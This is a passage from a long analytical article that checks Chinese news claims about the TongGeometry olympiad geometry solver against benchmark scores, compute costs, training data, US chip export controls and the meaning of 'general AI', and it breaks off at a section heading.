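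InternGeometry, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead starts from a general reasoning model and has it work with a rule engine over a long exchange (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*). At each step, the model reasons in ordinary language, then either adds a point or proposes an intermediate fact for the engine to prove. The engine reports whether the step succeeded, which the model uses to decide what to try next. A summary of earlier attempts keeps the record short enough for the model to use.

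The model trained on problems that became harder as it improved. It learned little from problems that were too hard at first, because it almost never solved them, and easy problems alone didn't prepare it for the IMO.

InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 problems, including all 42 that AlphaGeometry2 had solved. It was allowed up to 256 attempts at each problem and 200 steps per attempt, or as many as 51,200 exchanges with the engine per problem. The engine checks every step, so the number of attempts doesn't undermine the proofs, but the score reflects a very extensive search.

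When Zhao and colleagues removed their model's ability to propose intermediate facts and let it suggest only new points, as TongGeometry's policy model does, the results became significantly worse. This fits the weakness that the TongGeometry paper acknowledges on problems that need several linked points. A person solving such a problem usually proves something useful before deciding what to draw next.

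Zhao and colleagues compare InternGeometry with AlphaGeometry2 and Seed-Geometry but not with TongGeometry. They posted their paper in December 2025, the month before TongGeometry's journal article appeared. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it for 2026. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), another paper from that December, cites the TongGeometry preprint and also claims the gold-medal level in its title.

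The table gives the main published scores.

| System | First published | IMO-AG-30 | IMO-AG-50 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AlphaGeometry | January 2024 | 25 | 27 |
| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry | April 2024 | 27 | – |
| TongGeometry | December 2024 | 30 | – |
| AlphaGeometry2 | February 2025 | 30 | 42 |
| Seed-Geometry | July 2025 | – | 43 |
| InternGeometry | December 2025 | – | 44 |
| Average gold medalist | – | 25.9 | 40.9 |

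These results complicate the South China Morning Post's story of a Chinese system beating American ones, which Peking University reposted. Chinese teams had the two highest scores on the fuller set in January 2026, but neither score was TongGeometry's. The main "US competitor" came from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by an American company.

### General-purpose models catch up

All the systems in the table are specialists. General-purpose language models were useless at IMO geometry when Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, but that changed within a year.

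At the IMO in July 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both reached the gold-medal level. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that each earned full credit on five of the six problems, for 35 of 42 points. Both solved the geometry problem and missed one about covering a grid with tiles. They read the problems as the contestants did and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so no translation was needed. A year earlier, DeepMind's entry had combined AlphaGeometry2 with AlphaProof, a separate prover for other subjects, and finished one point below the gold-medal cutoff.

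The specialist systems AlphaGeometry2, InternGeometry, Seed-Geometry and TongGeometry also solved the 2025 geometry problem. AlphaGeometry2 took 20 seconds, starting from the original wording, which Gemini translated into formal language. The problem can't rank these systems because they all solved it, but it is a valuable test because earlier benchmarks couldn't have contaminated it.

Some of the strongest systems at that contest had a separate component for geometry. ByteDance's entry used Seed-Geometry for the geometry problem and wrote its other proofs in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics. The ByteDance team handled geometry separately because Lean had too little support for olympiad geometry. The entry proved four of the six problems by the deadline and a fifth afterward. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that also had a separate geometry component and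 reached the gold-medal level.

The one advantage the specialized systems still have is that a program can check their proofs. The solutions from Gemini Deep Think and the OpenAI model needed human judges.

By September 2026, the largest companies' private models were no longer the only ones at gold-medal level. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes how to train Nemotron, a family of openly available models, for olympiad mathematics. Its short history of the field covers AlphaGeometry, AlphaGeometry2, the Lean provers and the general-purpose models of 2025, but not TongGeometry.

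## How much computing power and data it needed

The Chinese reports also presented TongGeometry as needing far less computing power than its rival, AlphaGeometry. According to the Xinhua text that China Daily ran, AlphaGeometry "requires massive computing clusters", while TongGeometry needs "just a single consumer-grade GPU" (graphics card). Yang makes the same comparison and gives the RTX 4090 as an example of such a card.

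Both reports lump together the computing needed to generate training problems, train the language models on them, and run the finished system on each new problem. TongGeometry saves a great deal of computing in the last step, but generating its data took about as much as generating AlphaGeometry's.

| Cost | TongGeometry | AlphaGeometry |
|---|---|---|
| Generating data | 10,368 cores for 30 days | 100,000 workers for 72 hours |
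| Training the models | Eight A800 graphics cards | 16 TPUv3 chips |
| Solving a problem | 32 cores and one RTX 4090 | 246 cores and four V100s |
| Time to solve | 38 minutes at most | Hardware sized to meet a 90-minute limit |

### Solving a problem

Zhang and colleagues ran TongGeometry on a desktop machine with an Intel i9-13900KF processor and one RTX 4090. They report 32 processor cores, but the chip has 24 cores and 32 threads, so they presumably mean threads. None of the 30 IMO problems took more than 38 minutes, so the whole set took at most 19 hours. The actual total was probably much lower, because TongGeometry's rules solve 18 of the problems without the language models.

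The preprint compares this with 246 cores, four V100 cards and 90 minutes for AlphaGeometry, but the 90 minutes was not a measured running time. DeepMind's experiment used four graphics cards and a pool of 10,000 processor workers (programs running in parallel), shared across all 30 problems. Trinh and colleagues recorded how long the rule engine took on each problem and how fast the language model ran, then used those speeds to calculate the hardware a single problem would need to finish within a contest's time limit. The instructions for AlphaGeometry's public code, which the software index ecosyste.ms reproduces, list that hardware as four V100s and 250 workers.

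The 90 minutes is therefore a limit DeepMind chose to match the contest. With twice the hardware, AlphaGeometry would have needed roughly half the time. *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026), a newspaper article by Chik that Peking University reposted, describes TongGeometry as "taking less than half the time" of its US competitors. That phrase compares the time TongGeometry took on its slowest problem with the 90-minute limit.

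Total work is a better measure than time. TongGeometry's slowest problem used 32 cores for 38 minutes, or about 20 core-hours. AlphaGeometry's budget was 246 cores for 90 minutes, or 369 core-hours, about 18 times as much. For the graphics cards, the ratio is between nine and ten. The saving is large, though these ratios overstate it somewhat because TongGeometry's RTX 4090 cards are faster and about five years newer than AlphaGeometry's V100s. On the other hand, 38 minutes is TongGeometry's longest time on any of the 30 problems, including the five that AlphaGeometry never solved.

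AlphaGeometry is still useful without a cluster. When Trinh and colleagues made its search 64 times narrower, it solved 21 of the 30 problems. If the hardware needed shrinks in proportion, about four processor cores would be enough for that search. DeepMind's public code omits many of the team's internal speed improvements, so outside users would have to wait longer. A fair comparison on a desktop computer might be 30 problems for TongGeometry and about 21 for AlphaGeometry. Xinhua's readers would have assumed that AlphaGeometry couldn't run on a desktop at all.

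### Where the saving comes from

Most of the computing needed to solve a problem goes into running the rule engine repeatedly on slightly different figures. AlphaGeometry's language model generates up to 32 constructions for each figure, and the system carries up to 512 figures from one round to the next. A full round can therefore produce 16,384 candidates, and there can be up to 16 rounds. AlphaGeometry runs its rules on each valid candidate until one leads to a proof.

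TongGeometry avoids much of this work because its value model picks 64 of the 256 candidates for the engine to try. If one run of the engine takes 30 seconds on one core, a 32-core machine would need four minutes for all 256 runs and one minute for 64. The value model takes some time to score the candidates, but a language model can score many short texts together on a graphics card.

The saving grows over several rounds, because each figure the system tries can lead to many more. But the value model could rank the right construction 65th, and then the engine would never receive it.

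It is hard to tell how much of the overall saving comes from the value model. Zhang and colleagues wrote that it helps "under a resource-constrained environment", which makes sense, since a system with unlimited cores could try everything. But TongGeometry solved 28 of the 30 IMO problems on the same desktop machine without the value model, so something else must be reducing the work too.

The most likely explanation is the rule engine. Whenever AlphaGeometry's algebra module derives a new equation, it has to identify which of the original equations the new one depends on. Doing this exactly requires solving an optimization problem to find the smallest combination of known equations that adds up to the new one. Each of TongGeometry's rules starts from particular facts, so the program can record those facts when it applies the rule. Zhang and colleagues call AlphaGeometry's engine "redundant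 and suboptimal".

A program called HAGeo is further evidence that the engine matters. Researchers at Microsoft, ETH Zurich and UCLA described it in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. They kept AlphaGeometry's combination of rules and algebra but rewrote the slowest rules and the code. On the same machine, the average time for the IMO problems fell from 42.77 to 1.75 seconds.

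When they then had the program add points at random instead of using the language model, it solved 25 of the 30 problems, as many as DeepMind reported for AlphaGeometry. HAGeo chooses its points a little more carefully, by measuring the drawing and looking for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. Points like these are often useful in a proof. HAGeo solved 28 this way, with no neural network and no graphics card.

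That result dates from 2 December 2025, eight weeks before the news about TongGeometry. TongGeometry had a better score, a perfect one, and did run on "a single consumer-grade GPU", as claimed. But by then a program could outscore the average gold medalist on this test without a graphics card, so the hardware claim was less remarkable than it had been in December 2024.

The news reports also compared TongGeometry's computing needs with those of an old system, the first AlphaGeometry. Chervonyi and colleagues had improved both the rule engine and the search for AlphaGeometry2, so the figures of 246 cores and four V100s don't apply to the newer version.

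### Generating the problems

The search that produced TongGeometry's training data was a very large computation. It ran on 10,368 cores for 30 days, and

10,368 × 30 × 24 = 7,464,960,

or about 7.5 million core-hours. TongGeometry's 32-core desktop machine would have needed nearly 27 years. If a core-hour costs two cents, which is only an illustrative price, the search cost about $150,000.

Generating AlphaGeometry's data took 100,000 workers 72 hours, or 7.2 million worker-hours, which is within 4% of TongGeometry's total. The two totals may not be exactly comparable, since a worker isn't necessarily a whole core and the processors may have run at different speeds, but there is no sign that TongGeometry used less computing power.

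Zhang and colleagues don't claim that TongGeometry needed less computing power than AlphaGeometry to generate its data. They write in the preprint's abstract that it found its 6.7 billion theorems "within the same computational budget" as AlphaGeometry, and the journal abstract has almost the same wording. Yang and Xinhua both mention AlphaGeometry's "costly computational resources" but not that TongGeometry's developers used just as much computing to make their own data.

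A consumer-grade machine is enough for TongGeometry to solve problems, and presumably to search for a few new ones, but not for the search that made it famous. The preprint's claim that such a machine is enough for the system's "full capabilities" could therefore cause a similar confusion.

The team can claim that TongGeometry found far more problems than AlphaGeometry with the same computing budget. AlphaGeometry's data contained about 9 million theorems that need auxiliary constructions, and TongGeometry found more than 700 times as many. But many of TongGeometry's problems share a setup, and counting only its 71 million different pairs of context and auxiliaries lowers the ratio to about eight. That ratio understates TongGeometry's advantage if some of AlphaGeometry's 9 million theorems also share a figure, as they probably do.

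Part of the improvement comes from producing fewer duplicates. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry generated about 500 million examples and discarded four-fifths of them as duplicates, while about 65% of the pairs in TongGeometry's search were unique. Statistics from past olympiads also helped by steering the search toward figures whose theorems tend to need an extra point. Only 9% of the theorems from AlphaGeometry's random figures needed one.

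### Training the models

Both teams trained their systems on far fewer chips than the thousands that companies use to train large general-purpose models. In the journal article, Zhang and colleagues report using eight A800 cards, which are data-center hardware rather than consumer products. Trinh and colleagues used 16 of Google's TPUv3 chips. These counts don't show which team spent more, because the cost also depends on how long the chips ran.

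DeepMind trained a small model from scratch, using only generated geometry. The model had 151 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Zhang and colleagues instead fine-tuned existing language models, and the preprint cites DeepSeek-Coder, which had already been trained on a large body of computer code. Fine-tuning is a sensible way to save effort, but it relies on earlier training done by someone else.

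TongGeometry's training text came to about 10 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads). That is about one and a half tokens for each of the 6.7 billion problems, far too few to write a problem down, so the models must have learned from a small fraction of the collection. If an example takes about 140 tokens, 10 billion tokens would cover roughly one example for each of the 71 million pairs. The team may have chosen the examples this way, but that is a guess.

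AlphaGeometry's training text was probably similar in size. More than 90% of its 100 million examples were shorter than 200 tokens, and the model could process at most 1,024 at a time, so the total can't have been much above 28 billion tokens. The two systems split text into tokens differently, so the comparison is rough.

### "Small data, big task"

Zhu Yixin told the Chinese reporters that TongGeometry realizes the "small data, big task" paradigm. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020), which Zhu Yixin wrote with Zhang Chi, Zhu Songchun and others, had called for "small data for big tasks". This meant that a single AI system should learn to do many different things from little training data.

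That paper is mostly about computer vision. One of its examples is a person making tea, who uses the same eyes to find the kettle, pick it up and notice when the water has boiled. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with "big data for small tasks", in which developers train a system on massive amounts of data for one narrow job.

By this definition, TongGeometry is closer to the approach its authors were criticizing. It works only on plane geometry, and its language models learned from billions of tokens on the subject. Olympiad problems are hard, so "big task" may now mean a difficult task instead of a wide range of tasks. That is a different claim from the one in 2020, and it would also apply to chess programs.

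The slogan makes more sense if "data" means data from people. The team took statistics from 196 past problems, and a program generated the training examples and their answers, so nobody had to write proofs or label examples by hand. This is an advantage in a subject with few machine-readable proofs, and it supports Zhu's statement that the method "does not depend on massive labeled data".

AlphaGeometry has the same advantage, and arguably more of it, because DeepMind's team used no past problems to guide its data. The title of its paper ends "without human demonstrations". The table compares what went into each system.

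| | TongGeometry | AlphaGeometry |
|---|---|---|
| Past problems used to guide the data | 196, as statistics | None |
| Proofs written or labeled by people | None | None |
| Generated problems that need auxiliaries | 6.7 billion | 9 million |
| Tokens of training text | About 10 billion | At most about 28 billion |
| Language model at the start | Already trained | Untrained |

Xinhua says that AlphaGeometry's training "relies heavily on large-scale synthetic datasets", but so does TongGeometry's. A few paragraphs later, it quotes Zhu praising TongGeometry for using small data. TongGeometry's synthetic dataset is far larger than AlphaGeometry's, although its models were trained on only part of it. Zhao and colleagues similarly criticize AlphaGeometry2 and other specialist solvers, which they say "rely heavily on large-scale data synthesis and search", as TongGeometry also does.

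Zhu also said that the method "evolves through internal logic". The rule engine derives every training problem by logic, with no outside answers. But "evolves" suggests a system that keeps improving by learning from its own results, as some game-playing programs do. TongGeometry's language models were not used in the search that produced their training data, so nothing they learned could improve that search.

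Large amounts of data may matter less in this field than either side's publicity implies. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 of the 30 IMO problems when Trinh and colleagues trained it on a fifth of its data. HAGeo solved 28 without training on any examples, so it shows what can be done with little data better than TongGeometry does, though it too handles only geometry.

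## Whether it was independently developed

Yang calls TongGeometry 自主研发, which China Daily printed in English as "independently developed". This is true if it means that a Chinese team built the system, but false if it means that the system needs no foreign parts, since the team trained and ran it on American chips. It is harder to say whether the ideas are the team's own, because much of the method came from earlier research, some of it Chinese.

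### What the phrase means in Chinese policy

The word 自主 ("independent" or "self-directed") has a long history in Chinese technology policy. In 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, made 自主创新 ("indigenous innovation") a national goal in its 15-year plan for science and technology. It defined the term to cover original inventions, new combinations of existing technology, and improvements to technology that China had imported and absorbed. A system can therefore meet this definition even if it borrows heavily from abroad.

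A stricter term, 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), concerns supply, particularly whether a foreign government could cut it off. Xi Jinping used it at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, when he called for an independent and controllable base of AI hardware and software. He named advanced chips and basic software as technologies that China still had to master. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee recommended faster "self-reliance" in science and technology for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, and asked for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fields such as integrated circuits. The National People's Congress approved the plan in March 2026.

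Yang and Xinhua never call TongGeometry "independent and controllable", and they would have had trouble justifying it.

Under Chinese government procurement rules that took effect on 1 January 2026, goods count as domestic if they are made in China and a large enough share of their component costs is incurred there. The phrase 自主研发 ("independently developed") has no such test, so newspapers can apply it to almost anything Chinese engineers have built.

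The China Daily text also describes TongGeometry as a milestone in "self-developed logic cores". Yang's Chinese sentence says roughly that Chinese researchers have developed key technology of their own in the logical core of automated reasoning, which presumably means the software that derives one geometric fact from another. The sentence has nothing to do with chips, but a reader of the English who knows about China's efforts to make its own chips could easily misunderstand, because "logic core" sounds like part of a processor.

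### Where the proof method came from

TongGeometry's rule engine belongs to a line of research that began in Beijing. Wu Wen-tsün developed the algebraic method of proof now called Wu's method at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in the late 1970s. Chou Shang-Ching took it to the University of Texas at Austin and wrote a doctoral thesis on it there in 1984. Chou later moved to Wichita State University in Kansas and worked with two researchers from the academy: Gao Xiao-Shan, who had studied under Wu in Beijing, and Zhang Jing-Zhong, from its computing institute in Chengdu.

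Chou, Gao and Zhang wanted proofs that people could read, which Wu's algebra doesn't provide. In 1996 they published a way of proving theorems with full angles, which TongGeometry also uses. They then published *A deductive database approach to automated geometry theorem proving and discovering* (2000). They tried their program on 160 figures, and it found most of the known properties and a few that may have been new. The paper also discusses how to add auxiliary points.

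Zhang and colleagues' preprint cites both papers and describes their engine as a redesign of the deductive database method. DeepMind's team built on the same work. *GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a report on a geometry solver from Zhejiang University, traces the deductive database to the 2000 paper and describes AlphaGeometry as combining such a database with an algebraic engine. If this ancestry makes TongGeometry's engine Chinese, AlphaGeometry's is partly Chinese too.

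The technology's history is hard to describe as purely national. The deductive database had three authors, one of whom worked in Kansas, and they published their method openly 24 years before either system appeared.

### The borrowed model and the training recipe

TongGeometry's two language models both started as DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a model for writing computer code made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025), a survey of such models, describes DeepSeek-Coder as an open-source series with between 1.3 billion and 33 billion parameters, so the TongGeometry team chose the smallest. It is still more than eight times as large as the model DeepMind trained for AlphaGeometry.

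DeepSeek had already done most of the training. According to *SolEval* (2025), a test of models that write programs for blockchains, DeepSeek trained the series from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code and the rest English and Chinese text. That is about 200 times as much text as the TongGeometry team used for fine-tuning.

This part of the system can reasonably be called domestic, though the credit belongs to DeepSeek. But DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips, using code that programmers around the world had made public. When Zhang and colleagues describe their fine-tuning, they cite both the DeepSeek-Coder paper and a DeepMind paper on matching a language model's size to the amount of training text. They presumably used the DeepMind paper as a guide.

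The training examples were generated with the method that DeepMind had published for AlphaGeometry, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. But in December 2024 they also described TongGeometry as a two-year project, which means they began about a year before the AlphaGeometry paper came out. They may have thought of some of the method themselves, though the preprint doesn't show how much, and DeepMind published it first.

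The method for choosing contest problems also has a foreign source. Its scoring rules are based partly on GeoGen and on advice from GeoGen's author, Patrik Bak of Slovakia. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, the paper on the rival program HAGeo, describes TongGeometry's whole method of generating problems as "similar to GeoGen". That description is accurate for how the program draws figures, but not for how it handles proofs. The American coach Evan Chen worked only on finished proposals, not on the program.

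None of this is improper. Nearly all research builds on earlier work in this way, and Zhang and colleagues credit these people and papers. Yang and Xinhua did not mention them.

### What the team added

Zhang and colleagues present five things as their own: describing the possible figures as a finite tree, writing each figure in one standard form (the canonical ordering), keeping track of symmetry, redesigning the rules so they need no separate algebra module, and adding a value model to guide the search.

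The redesigned rules are the easiest of these to credit. In 2024, Trinh and colleagues tested a deductive database without algebra on the 30 IMO problems, and it solved seven. TongGeometry's rules solve 18. Chou, Gao and Zhang's database already worked without algebra in 2000, but solving 18 problems instead of seven with the same kind of engine is a large improvement.

The value model is less clearly the team's own idea. Pairing a policy model with a value model came from Go-playing programs, and in 2022 researchers at Meta applied the method to theorem proving in HyperTree, which Zhang and colleagues cite. The team's contribution was to apply it to olympiad geometry.

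According to *Seed-Prover*, ByteDance's engineers kept the standard form for figures when they built Seed-Geometry, and they used statistics from past contests to guide the search for training problems. They dropped the value model and went back to the older practice of ranking candidates by the probability that the language model gives them.

That choice suggests that the standard form and the guided search will stay in use longer than the value model. The value model may still have helped TongGeometry, because its rule engine was much slower than ByteDance's and could try far fewer candidates.

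It is hard to judge how original the finite tree is. Any program that draws figures step by step explores a tree of some kind, and the tree is finite if the number of steps and the choices at each step are both limited. The new part of TongGeometry seems to be the combination of a search on this scale with duplicate removal, symmetry tracking and a proof of every problem it keeps. That combination would count as "integrated" innovation under the 2006 plan, and it is original work by ordinary academic standards.

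### The American chips

TongGeometry uses a desktop machine with an Nvidia RTX 4090 and an Intel processor, and its language models were trained on Nvidia A800 cards. Nvidia and Intel are American companies, though a Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes these Nvidia chips. Zhang and colleagues don't say who made the 10,368 processor cores that generated TongGeometry's problems.

Nvidia made the A800 to comply with American export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that reached two thresholds at once. The first was a processing power of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a connection speed to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached both. The A800 had the same processing power but slower connections, so Nvidia could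 legally sell it in China.

In October 2023 the department closed that gap by dropping the connection-speed test. The new rules covered the A800. They also covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card, because its processing power was above the limit.

| Card | Processing score | Connection speed | Restricted in October 2022? | Restricted under the 2023 rules? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
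| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | About 5,285 | About 64 GB/s | No | Yes |

The US government applied the change to the A800 on 23 October 2023 and to the RTX 4090 in mid-November. Sellers then needed its approval to ship either card to China. Nvidia soon released the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower version of the gaming card, for Chinese customers. The rules did not restrict ordinary desktop processors such as the i9-13900KF.

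There is no reason to think the team broke any rule. The controls apply to shipments, not to the use of cards already in China, and the project began while both cards were still on open sale there. But by the time its preprint appeared, a Chinese laboratory could no longer simply order the same equipment from Nvidia. Xi's "independent and controllable" goal is meant to end this kind of dependence.

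The team could probably have avoided Nvidia hardware. A model with 1.3 billion parameters is small by current standards, and Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend can run much larger ones. The rule engine is ordinary Python code and doesn't need a graphics card. Moving the system to Chinese hardware would take some work but doesn't look hard. Neither Yang nor Xinhua reports that anyone has done it.

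### Whether anyone else can run it

In the preprint's abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that TongGeometry's modest hardware needs will foster "widespread democratization of its use". Other people would need the program for that to happen. The team does not appear to have released its code, its trained models or its 6.7 billion problems. The preprint doesn't say where to get them, and neither BIGAI's page for the journal article nor Zhu Yixin's offers a download. The journal abstract mentions the "deployment of a preliminary system" based on TongGeometry. Even if outsiders can use that system, it wouldn't let them inspect the rules or repeat the tests.

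HAGeo's developers wrote in December 2025 that TongGeometry's technical details "remain unavailable". They were judging the preprint, and the journal article has since supplied some of the missing information, such as the number of candidates in each round of the search. The preprint does not list the rules that the engine's strength depends on, whereas Zhu and colleagues at Zhejiang University print their full set. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) compared open-source geometry provers in August 2026 and did not include TongGeometry.

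DeepMind has been more open. Trinh and colleagues put AlphaGeometry's code on GitHub under a license that lets anyone use and change it, and developers have copied the repository more than 500 times. Chervonyi and colleagues also give an address for AlphaGeometry2's code. HAGeo's developers have published their program and test problems.

Because AlphaGeometry is open, HAGeo's developers could examine its 25 IMO proofs. They reported that one was wrong, which would lower AlphaGeometry's score to 24. Checking each step by rule is supposed to prevent such mistakes, but the rules, the code and the translation of the problem can all contain errors. TongGeometry's 30 proofs may well be sound, and an IMO gold medalist approved its two proofs of the 2024 problem, but no outside group has reported checking the whole set.

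No one outside the team has reported reproducing TongGeometry's results. Chervonyi and colleagues, the HAGeo paper and *GenesisGeo* all mention its perfect score, but none ran the system. Zhu and colleagues wrote their own rule engine in C++ and trained their model partly on diagrams. Their system solved 29 of the 30 IMO problems, which is an independent success for the general approach but not a test of TongGeometry.

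Seed-Geometry comes closest to a replication. ByteDance's engineers followed the same steps, from the statistics on past problems to the traced proofs, and found more than 230 million problems in just over a week. The resulting solver was very strong, so the approach works. But they used a different engine, a different language model and a richer language for describing figures, so their success can't confirm TongGeometry's 38-minute limit or its 183 solved problems on the larger test set.

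ByteDance's team may not have been entirely separate from BIGAI's, either. Its listed contributors include a Chi Zhang, which is also the name of TongGeometry's first author, and a Chenrui Wei, which is also the name of the first author of AIPS, BIGAI's program for inequalities. Chi Zhang is a common name and the matches could be a coincidence, but two matches make it plausible that people with direct knowledge of BIGAI's work helped build Seed-Geometry.

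The TongGeometry team could run its system on problems that other people have chosen without releasing anything. HAGeo's developers have published a set of 409 olympiad problems, rated by difficulty, that they consider harder on average than the 30 IMO problems. Zhu and colleagues report solving 278 of them, but TongGeometry has no published score on the set.

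## Whether it is general AI

TongGeometry isn't general AI in either sense of the Chinese term 通用人工智能, which can mean general-purpose or human-level AI, because it works only on plane geometry. But it comes from an institute whose whole purpose is to build general AI, and there is a reasonable argument that it is part of that effort.

### One term, two meanings

In "artificial general intelligence", the word "general" describes the intelligence, so the phrase suggests a machine with a person's all-round intelligence. In the Chinese term 通用人工智能, 通用 ("general" or "general-purpose") comes first and describes the AI, so its natural opposite is special-purpose AI, such as a program that only recognizes faces.

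"AGI" and its Chinese counterpart started out with the same meaning. Kuo interviewed two CSET analysts, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, for *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*. They credit the researcher Ben Goertzel with popularizing "AGI" in the early 2000s, and say that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same idea. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order, but he kept "AGI" because people might misunderstand "GAI".

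Hannas and Chang have argued both for and against treating "AGI" and 通用人工智能 as equivalent. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) avoided "AGI" because readers associate it too closely with human minds. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that 通用人工智能 meant more broadly capable AI, which might turn out weaker or stronger than a person. In the interview with Kuo, Hannas and Chang consider the question settled because Chinese writers use the two terms interchangeably and often print "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

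CSET has translated the same six-character Chinese term in two ways. In its translation of an interview with Zhu Songchun from a Peking University forum in January 2025, the translator chose "general purpose AI", explaining that Chinese writers usually use the term to mean a broadly capable system. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* translates it as "AGI".

Chinese officials mostly seem to use 通用人工智能 in its more modest sense. In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to its development. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, this was the first time a summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted it. The state-run Economic Daily defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged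 debate on whether China is racing toward AGI, cites a People's Daily article from a couple of months later that contrasted general-purpose AI, which can do multiple tasks, with specialized AI.

Officials' later actions fit that explanation. The Beijing city government put the term in the titles of two policy documents that mostly promised computing power and data to developers of large models. The industry ministry included it in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, from August 2025, is mainly about getting nearly every industry to adopt AI by 2035. Xinhua (2025) reported that, at the Politburo's AI study session that April, Xi Jinping wanted the work to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

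China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 has half a sentence on exploring ways to develop 通用人工智能. An online forum post reported this under the title *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. One reader replied that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was a better translation than "AGI".

The choice of words affects how foreigners judge China's intentions. Johnson (2025) argues that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy and traces this to a 2017 national plan. An English translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an article from China's army newspaper, objects that much of Johnson's evidence fits "general-purpose AI" better. Rong and Hu make the stronger meaning clear by giving the Chinese term once and then using the English letters "AGI" throughout, for a technology that might one day surpass people and escape their control.

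If translators always write "AGI", a policy about versatile software can read like a race to build a machine equal to a person, but avoiding the term altogether will hide the cases where the author does mean such a machine.

BIGAI uses 通用人工智能 to mean AGI. Its 2026 brochure gives "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" as the term's international academic name, and its logo builds part of the character 通 from the letters A, G and I. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes BIGAI as the only Chinese AI lab that openly makes AGI its sole mission. Xinhua's "(AGI)" is therefore a fair translation of the term as BIGAI uses it, but applying the term to TongGeometry was a mistake in either language.

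### What BIGAI is trying to build

Zhu Songchun wants to reach AGI without copying the companies that lead in large language models. In the interview from the Peking University forum, Zhu criticized the belief that general AI is simply a matter of big data, big computing power and large models. Zhu sees this belief as part of a "U.S.-dominated narrative" that persuades other countries they can't compete, and thinks China needs its own narrative. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes other Chinese scientists who share some of the technical doubts.

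BIGAI researchers set out their objections to language models in *Brain in a Vat* (2023). The title comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a brain kept alive in a tank and wired to a computer. Such a brain may use the word "vat", but it has never had contact with a real vat, so it doesn't mean quite what we mean by the word. The researchers argue that language models are in the same position, since they learn only which words tend to follow which. On this view, people supply the meaning when they read a model's answers.

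They also found a model repeating itself with only slight changes of wording. That objection is weaker now, because much stronger models have replaced those of 2023. The argument about meaning doesn't depend on how well a model performs, so better models can't settle it as easily.

BIGAI's alternative is a theory that starts with values and divides an agent into two parts. V, the "heart", is a function that scores how good a situation is for the agent. U, or "reason", represents the state and laws of the physical and social world. V is supposed to drive U. For example, an agent that values a clean kitchen would notice a spill, decide to deal with it without being told to, and then work out where to find a cloth.

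Tongtong, the simulated child, is the main demonstration. In remarks to the state broadcaster CGTN, printed in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu Songchun described how Tongtong's world has grown. It began as a little room with toys on a desktop, where Tongtong learned to pick things up and stack them. The developers then added a larger room for walking and dancing, and then a three-bedroom apartment with parents, grandparents and a younger brother. They later added a kindergarten and a town, where Tongtong had to go back and forth between people to find out who was responsible for a cat. BIGAI puts Tongtong's intelligence at the level of a five- or six-year-old, based on tests the institute designed.

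The brochure describes a whole family of products with similar names.

| Name | BIGAI's description |
|---|---|
| TongOS | Operating system for general AI agents |
| TongPL | Programming language for building agents |
| TongSim | Simulated world for training and testing them |
| TongVerse | Research platform that real people and robots can join |
| TongTest | Rating standard with five levels |
| TongAI | Prototype agents that run on these tools |
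| Tong Brain | Perception, decision and movement software for robots |
| Tongtong | "General agent" in the form of a little girl |

TongGeometry doesn't appear among these products, although the brochure mentions an event from late March 2026, two months after the paper came out. Zhang and colleagues don't mention using any of the products in the preprint. The shared name seems to reflect a common owner and ambition more than a common technology.

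China Daily lists Peking University's AI institute in Wuhan among TongGeometry's participants, and the city is trying similar ideas on a larger scale. CSET reports tests there of "embodied" AI, which supplements large static models with agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings. The city's plans include a nationwide rollout. In 2021 a research institute, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform there for general AI that is, in the policy phrase, "independent and controllable" (自主可控通用人工智能).

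### The case for the label

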